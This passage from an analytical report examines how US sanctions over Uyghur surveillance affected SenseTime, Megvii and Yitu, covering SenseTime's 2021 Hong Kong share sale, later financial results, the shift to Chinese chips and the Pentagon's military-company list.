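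The second allegation clearly matches the July 2019 filing, although the filing gave examples of possible searches and the Treasury described them as an ability that SenseTime had "highlighted". The "particular focus" is harder to confirm, because neither the filing nor the published reporting shows that identifying Uyghurs was the main purpose of SenseTime's software.

The same announcement describes the IJOP, the Xinjiang police platform, at some length but does not connect SenseTime to it. Citing press reports, the Treasury said the IJOP "looks exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance". This conflicts with Human Rights Watch's finding that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang. The Treasury may have confused the IJOP with the camera systems the New York Times had found in other parts of China.

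In *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, the US Treasury alleged that a Megvii subsidiary, Beijing Kuangshi Technology, had created "customized software" for the surveillance of ethnic minorities, including a program that could recognise Uyghurs and "send automated alarms to government authorities". The claim about alarms matches Huawei's test report and is close to the Washington Post's wording. The test report does not support the word "customized", since it lists the alert among the software's basic functions. If anything, that is worse for Megvii, because it suggests the alert was a standard feature available to any buyer. The Treasury also noted that Megvii had exported face recognition to Thailand and Pakistan, but it did not allege that anyone there had used it against minorities.

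The Treasury said Yitu had helped develop face recognition that was part of China's growing camera networks and "looks exclusively for Uyghurs". It added that Yitu had opened an overseas office to sell to foreign police. The main public support for the first claim is still the New York Times investigation. No test report or patent filing like those of the other two companies had appeared, so the public evidence against Yitu was the thinnest of the three.

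Introducing its 16 December announcement, the Treasury said that all eight companies "actively support" the surveillance of minorities, particularly Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but it described specific activity there for only five of them. It alleged, for instance, that SenseTime's former partner Leon had helped to build the IJOP, and that the surveillance company SenseNets had tracked more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang. It alleged nothing comparable about Megvii or Yitu, or about SenseTime six days earlier. Its published grounds for these three concerned what their software could do and, for Megvii and Yitu, exports.

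SenseTime rejected the decision the next day. In its *Company Statement* (2021), it called the accusations "unfounded", said they reflected "a fundamental misperception of our Company", and regretted being caught up in "geopolitical tension". The statement did not mention the patent filing.

According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions*, SenseTime told investors in its prospectus that its sales to customers in Xinjiang had complied with Chinese law, had peaked at 0.6% of revenue in 2019 and had fallen to nothing in the first half of 2021. Yet in October 2019, the year when Xinjiang's share of revenue was the highest of the four years covered by the prospectus, SenseTime had said that it had no business there.

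### SenseTime's share sale

SenseTime had published that prospectus on 7 December 2021, three days before the Treasury's decision. It offered 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, to raise up to about $767 million. Earlier reports had put the target at $2 billion. Ten per cent of the shares were for the Hong Kong public and the rest for international investors, including large American institutions. Unlike Megvii in 2019, SenseTime had no American bank among its Hong Kong underwriters.

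SenseTime planned to set the price of its shares on Friday 10 December. That day Bloomberg's *U.S. to Add SenseTime to Investment Blacklist Ahead of IPO* reported that the Treasury was about to act. Bloomberg's source said that the government had timed the decision for Human Rights Day, so it may have coincided with the pricing by chance.

On Monday 13 December SenseTime postponed the sale so that investors could consider the Treasury's decision. It promised to refund everyone who had applied for shares and to give the interest earned on their money to the Community Chest of Hong Kong, a charity. It said it "remains committed to completing" the listing soon. The notice still described the offer as open to large institutional buyers in the United States.

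The sale resumed a week later, on Monday 20 December, with the same number of shares and the same price range. SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* now excluded American investors, even from the part of the sale meant for the Hong Kong public, so a US citizen living in the city could not apply.

SenseTime had also changed its cornerstone investors, who commit before a Hong Kong share sale to buy a fixed amount. The overseas ones had left, according to Yicai Global's *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors*, but the total rose from $450 million to about $512 million. SenseTime listed nine:

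| Cornerstone investor | Commitment (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund | 200.0 |
| Xuhui Capital | 150.0 |
| Guosheng Overseas HK | 72.5 |
| Guotai Junan Investments | 38.0 |
| SAIC HK | 30.0 |
| Shanghai AI Fund | 6.0 |
| Taizhou Culture & Tourism | 5.1 |
| HKSTP Venture Fund | 5.0 |
| C-MER | 5.0 |

Most of this money came from the Chinese state. The State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund and controls the fund's largest shareholder. The government of Shanghai's Xuhui district provided all of Xuhui Capital's money. The city of Shanghai owns Guosheng and the three companies that set up the Shanghai AI Fund. Together these four investors committed $428.5 million, about 84% of the cornerstone total and more than half of the whole sale.

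Applications closed on 23 December, and SenseTime published the results on 29 December in its *Announcement of Offer Price and Allotment Results*. It had priced the shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of the range. The sale raised about HK$5.78 billion ($743 million) before costs, according to Caixin's *China's Biggest AI Startup Aims to Raise $742 Million in Hong Kong* (2021), and SenseTime expected to keep HK$5.55 billion. The Hong Kong public applied for about five times the shares set aside for it, and international investors applied for about one and a half times theirs. The cornerstone investors took 69% of all the shares.

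The shares began trading on Thursday 30 December and rose that day, as Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime's Shares Pop on Delayed Hong Kong Debut* reported. The Treasury's decision had delayed the results of the sale by 13 days, from 16 to 29 December, but had not reduced the number of shares sold. It may have lowered the price, but the range was so narrow that the top price would have raised only HK$210 million more. Its clearest effect was on who bought the shares. State-backed investors in China made the sale possible without American money, although SenseTime might have managed without them on worse terms.

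### Which SenseTime the Treasury named

SenseTime's lawyers said the ban did not require the company to exclude Americans. The Treasury had listed SenseTime Group Limited, a wholly owned subsidiary of the company selling the shares, SenseTime Group Inc., which was registered in the Cayman Islands. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, which had made a similar argument about the export blacklist, advised that Americans could lawfully buy the parent's shares, both in the sale and afterwards.

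The lawyers' argument starts from the order's wording, which bans trading in the securities "of any person listed". The parent was not on the list. The order also covers securities that derive from a listed company's publicly traded securities or give exposure to them, and shares in a parent normally give investors an interest in its subsidiaries. But the subsidiary on the list, SenseTime Group Limited, had no publicly traded securities and no plans to issue any, so the lawyers reasoned that the parent's shares could not give exposure to them.

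They also relied on the Treasury's published guidance. OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* states that the ban applies to a subsidiary of a company on the list only if the subsidiary is on the list too, and that the ownership rule for blocked assets does not apply. This supports the general principle that the Treasury must name each company, but less directly than the lawyers' summary suggests, because the passage does not mention parent companies. The order does forbid transactions meant to evade the ban, but SenseTime had chosen its Cayman parent for the stock listing before the Treasury acted.

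The lawyers' reading is probably legally correct, but it has the strange result that the Treasury's listing of SenseTime Group Limited banned no trades. The Treasury probably did not intend this when it acted on the day SenseTime was due to price its shares. It could apparently have listed the parent on the same grounds, since the order covers companies that own a surveillance business indirectly, and the parent owned Shenzhen SenseTime through SenseTime Group Limited. The Treasury did not explain in its announcement why it chose the subsidiary.

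SenseTime excluded Americans anyway, citing the "dynamic and evolving nature" of US rules. Even if the Treasury had blacklisted the parent on 10 December, Americans could have legally bought shares that month, because the ban would not have taken effect until 8 February 2022. But they would then have had to sell by 10 December 2022 or risk being unable to. SenseTime warned investors that the Treasury might still blacklist the parent, and that its share price could fall if existing American shareholders sold.

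## Listings, money and chips after the sanctions, 2020 to 2026

Of the three companies, only SenseTime has sold shares to the public. Megvii and Yitu both sought to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, but neither had listed anywhere by August 2026. That month, TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？* ("Where did SenseTime's 600 million in profit come from?") counted only SenseTime and CloudWalk as listed companies among China's "four little AI dragons". The New York Times had named CloudWalk, a face-recognition firm, alongside the other three in 2019.

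### Megvii and Yitu without a listing

Yitu withdrew its Shanghai application in 2021, under scrutiny from Chinese regulators. In August of that year, Bloomberg News reported that the company was considering Hong Kong instead. The Treasury's investment ban came in December, too late to have caused the withdrawal. The export blacklist may have contributed by putting Yitu's chip supply at risk, but it did not rule out a Shanghai listing, since CloudWalk was on the same blacklist and listed there in 2022.

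Yitu had also looked for customers abroad. In 2018 it opened an office in Singapore and agreed to supply face-recognition software to the Royal Malaysia Police.

Megvii began preparing to list in Shanghai in September 2020, after its Hong Kong application lapsed, but it is still a private company. It laid off staff in several departments in 2022. Accounts of the layoffs attribute them to US sanctions and tension between the US and China, but Megvii had made heavy losses before the blacklisting and might have had to cut costs anyway.

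The sanctions had a clearer effect on Megvii's American investors. By February 2024 GGV Capital, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, had announced that it intended to sell its stake. The Treasury's ban did not require this, since Megvii had no publicly traded securities. But venture investors often sell their shares after a company lists, and Americans could sell Megvii's securities without a licence only until December 2022. If Megvii had listed after that, GGV would probably have needed the Treasury's permission to sell. The ban therefore gave American shareholders a reason to sell while the company was still private.

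In July 2024 Megvii signed an agreement with the carmaker Geely and a district government in the south-western city of Chongqing to work on AI projects and internet-connected cars. That November Megvii's founder, Yin Qi, who was still its chief executive, became chairman of another carmaker, Lifan Technology.

### SenseTime's losses and first profit

As a listed company, SenseTime has to publish its accounts. The table gives its revenue and results in billions of yuan. The adjusted result leaves out share-based pay and some non-cash changes in the value of investments and preferred shares.

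| Period | Revenue | Reported result | Adjusted result | Generative AI as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.70 | −17.18 | about −1.4 | – |
| 2022 | 3.81 | −6.09 | −4.7 | 10.4% |
| 2023 | 3.41 | −6.49 | −5.4 | 34.8% |
| 2024 | 3.77 | −4.31 | −4.28 | 63.7% |
| 2025 | 5.01 | −1.78 | −1.96 | 72.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 2.91 | +0.62 | −0.39 | 79.9% |

Most of the figures come from SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The adjusted loss for 2021 is an estimate, worked back from the 2022 results reported in The Standard's *SenseTime's adjusted net loss widens 234pc*. The estimate implies that most of the large 2021 loss was a paper loss. The underlying business then deteriorated, and its losses peaked in 2023. Revenue did not exceed its 2021 level until 2025.

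In the first half of 2026, SenseTime made its first profit since listing, 617 million yuan, but the profit came from 2.13 billion yuan of "other gains". These were mostly increases in the value of companies it had invested in and gains from disposing of subsidiaries. Without the unrealised gains and other adjustments, it lost 386 million yuan. That figure still includes 521 million yuan from the disposals, without which the loss would have been about 900 million yuan. TMTPost pointed out that SenseTime's operations also used 764 million yuan in cash over the six months, more than in the same period a year earlier.

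Some of the improvement is real. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of sales) rose by a third compared with the first half of 2025, and research spending fell by 17%. SenseTime cut its staff from 6,113 at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025.

SenseTime sold its shares for HK$3.85 each in December 2021. They peaked at HK$9.70 in early 2022, when the company was worth HK$320 billion, according to China Money Network. In March 2024, after the 2023 results, they traded at HK$0.71 (Yicai Global's *SenseTime Sinks as Chinese AI Firm Posts Widening Losses Last Year*). On 27 August 2026, the day after SenseTime published its half-year profit, they fell as low as HK$1.42. That was 63% below the original sale price and valued the company at about HK$60 billion.

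### From city cameras to generative AI

Much of SenseTime's revenue once came from its Smart City division, which sold video-analysis systems to city authorities. The division's revenue fell by 48.8% in 2022, to 1.1 billion yuan, The Standard reported. That implies about 2.1 billion yuan in 2021, or nearly half of SenseTime's revenue. SenseTime said in its 2023 results that the share had dropped below 10%, which means less than 341 million yuan. From 2021 to 2023, the division's annual revenue fell by roughly 1.8 billion yuan, more than the 1.3 billion yuan fall in the company's total revenue.

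Unpaid bills were part of the reason for this change, which SenseTime called a "strategic pivot". In 2023 it wrote off or set aside 1.8 billion yuan, mainly for unpaid Smart City bills, according to Futu's *SenseTime (20 HK) Accelerating generative AI monetization*, a broker's note. In mid-2026, customers still owed SenseTime 3.26 billion yuan on bills more than three years old, 46.3% of its receivables, according to Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026). Those bills date from mid-2023 or earlier, so many are probably from city contracts.

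Generative AI has replaced the division. SenseTime uses the term for its language and image models, the products built on them, and the computing power it provides to other companies. The products include Raccoon, an office assistant, and Seko, which makes short video dramas.

Surveillance has almost certainly become a smaller part of SenseTime's business, but the accounts do not show how much smaller. The category closest to its old work is now "computer vision", which also includes uses unrelated to policing. Computer vision provided 17.1% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 27.8% in 2024. Its sales are growing again, however, with a 13.9% rise in that half-year to 497 million yuan.

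The two categories also overlap. About 60% of SenseTime's computer-vision projects in 2025 used its newer models, which handle both images and text, up from almost none in 2024. The company said in its annual report that an agent that combines visual reasoning with search was already in commercial use in "city-level application scenarios". Such a system could be as useful to a police force as to an office, and revenue categories don't show whether any of the software still labels faces by ethnicity.

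### The move to Chinese chips

Generative AI needs far more computing power than face recognition, and SenseTime increasingly gets it from Chinese chips. In 2024 a SenseTime vice president told Nikkei Asia that the company's Shanghai data centre used chips from Huawei and Biren, a Chinese start-up. By 2025 SenseTime was working with more than a dozen chip suppliers, including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon. It reported that it had adapted its platform to Huawei's Ascend 384 "super-node", which links hundreds of chips into one system. It also said it had trained a model of the physical world entirely on Chinese hardware.

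The switch takes a lot of engineering. SenseTime says it can run the main Chinese chips at up to 2.5 times the manufacturer's baseline performance by rewriting low-level software and splitting work between different kinds of chip. In August 2026 it was operating 48,000 petaFLOPS of computing power (one petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations per second), up from 40,400 when it published its 2025 results. It has built a cluster of Chinese chips in Saudi Arabia.

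The switch is not complete, though. In its half-year results, SenseTime distinguished "domestic" from "advanced" compute and said it used both to train its models. It did not define "advanced", but the contrast suggests foreign chips, probably Nvidia's. It also published a speed test run on the A800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. None of this is evidence that SenseTime broke US export rules, because a company can use chips it bought before a restriction or rent access to someone else's.

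It is hard to say how much of the change is due to the 2019 blacklist. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China, so SenseTime would have needed alternatives even without the listing. SenseTime's lawyers also read the blacklist as covering only one subsidiary. The effect on Megvii is easier to see, because it lost its supply of Nvidia chips in 2019, three years before the general restrictions, and had to change suppliers.

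### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a third list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. It added Megvii and Yitu in January 2024. A year later it added SenseTime, kept Yitu and removed Megvii, according to a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells. SenseTime called its inclusion "baseless" (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, digital ID firms land on DoD's list*). TechNode's *US Defense Department adds Tencent, CATL, SenseTime and CloudWalk to military list* (2025) reported that Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which were added at the same time, also objected.

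The Pentagon published the latest version of its list in June 2026, after posting a similar one in February and withdrawing it without explanation. SenseTime and Yitu are on the June list, but Megvii is not. The Pentagon lists only companies that it believes operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, so Megvii's absence does not clear it of anything. The export blacklist and the Treasury's ban do not depend on this list.

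The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives grounds unrelated to Xinjiang. In a two-sentence case against SenseTime, the department alleged an indirect affiliation with SASAC, the commission that manages China's state-owned companies, and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which it treats as a sign that a company contributes to the defence industry. It gave essentially the same grounds for Alibaba and Baidu. It alleged more about Yitu, saying that SASAC indirectly owns the company and that Yitu has indirect links to the Chinese army and to the agency that oversees the defence industry.

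The department did not describe any of these links. SenseTime may be linked to SASAC through the state-backed funds that bought its shares in 2021, though this is a guess. If so, the Treasury's ban may have helped strengthen that link, since state investors became more important to the share sale after overseas investors left.

In January 2025 the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the list as primarily a way to "name and shame" companies (Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List*). It now has more legal force. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), another law firm's note, explains two bans on defence contracts:

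- Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a company on the list, or with one that it controls.
- From 30 June 2027 the Pentagon may not buy goods or services from anyone else if they include goods or services from a company on the list. There is an exception for components.

The first ban probably has little effect on SenseTime and Yitu, since Chinese face-recognition companies were unlikely to win American defence contracts anyway. The second may matter more, because companies that sell to the Pentagon will have to check whether they are supplying SenseTime's or Yitu's software. Other rules penalise contractors that hire a lobbyist who also works for a company on the list. Private American companies outside defence contracting can still deal with SenseTime and Yitu, subject to the other sanctions.

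The Pentagon's list could also lead to a stricter investment ban. WilmerHale notes that a recent law gives the president two years to report to Congress on whether companies on that list also qualify for the Treasury's. The Pentagon, unlike the Treasury, listed SenseTime's parent company. If the Treasury listed it too, the lawyers' argument that Americans may buy the shares would no longer hold.

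### Sanctions and other causes

The effect of these sanctions is hard to measure. Economists often compare sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones, before and after. But the United States sanctioned all four leading face-recognition companies, as well as the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, so there is no obvious unsanctioned rival to compare them with. The remaining evidence is the timing of events and the companies' own explanations.

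SenseTime's revenue fell by 19% in 2022, the first full year after the investment ban. But neither that ban nor the export blacklist stopped Chinese cities from buying its video-analysis systems. When the 2023 results came out, the chief executive, Xu Li, blamed changes in the AI industry and the slump in smart-city projects, Yicai Global reported. The unpaid bills support Xu's account, though a company has reasons to play down sanctions to its investors.

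SenseTime also lost money because it spent heavily on research and development. In 2024 it spent 4.13 billion yuan, two and a half times its gross profit. Its gross profit had also fallen from 70% of revenue in 2021 to 44% in 2023. More expensive chips may have contributed to this fall, but the accounts do not separate the cost of the sanctions from the cost of moving into generative AI.

SenseTime did not run out of money either. In the first half of 2026 it took in 3.67 billion yuan from financing, mainly by selling new shares and from partners in its investment funds, and it ended June with about 13 billion yuan in cash and term deposits. It could probably have sold its shares for more if American funds had felt free to buy them, but how much more is unclear. TMTPost compared SenseTime with MiniMax, a Chinese developer of language models that had about two-sevenths of SenseTime's revenue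 in that half-year but a market value more than 70% higher. MiniMax's revenue had grown by 283%, against SenseTime's 23%. An investor quoted in the article said the market judged MiniMax on growth and SenseTime on efficiency, which would explain much of the gap in market value even without the sanctions.

Beijing's policies also cost SenseTime money. Its 2021 share sale had already shrunk to less than half the expected size during a Chinese crackdown on technology companies, before the Treasury acted.

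The sanctions probably did more lasting damage to Megvii than to SenseTime, because the export blacklist came while Megvii's planned Hong Kong listing still depended on foreign investors. Two years later, SenseTime could turn to state-backed Chinese funds. The effect on Yitu is the hardest to judge, because it withdrew its application to list in Shanghai under pressure from Chinese regulators and publishes no accounts comparable to SenseTime's.
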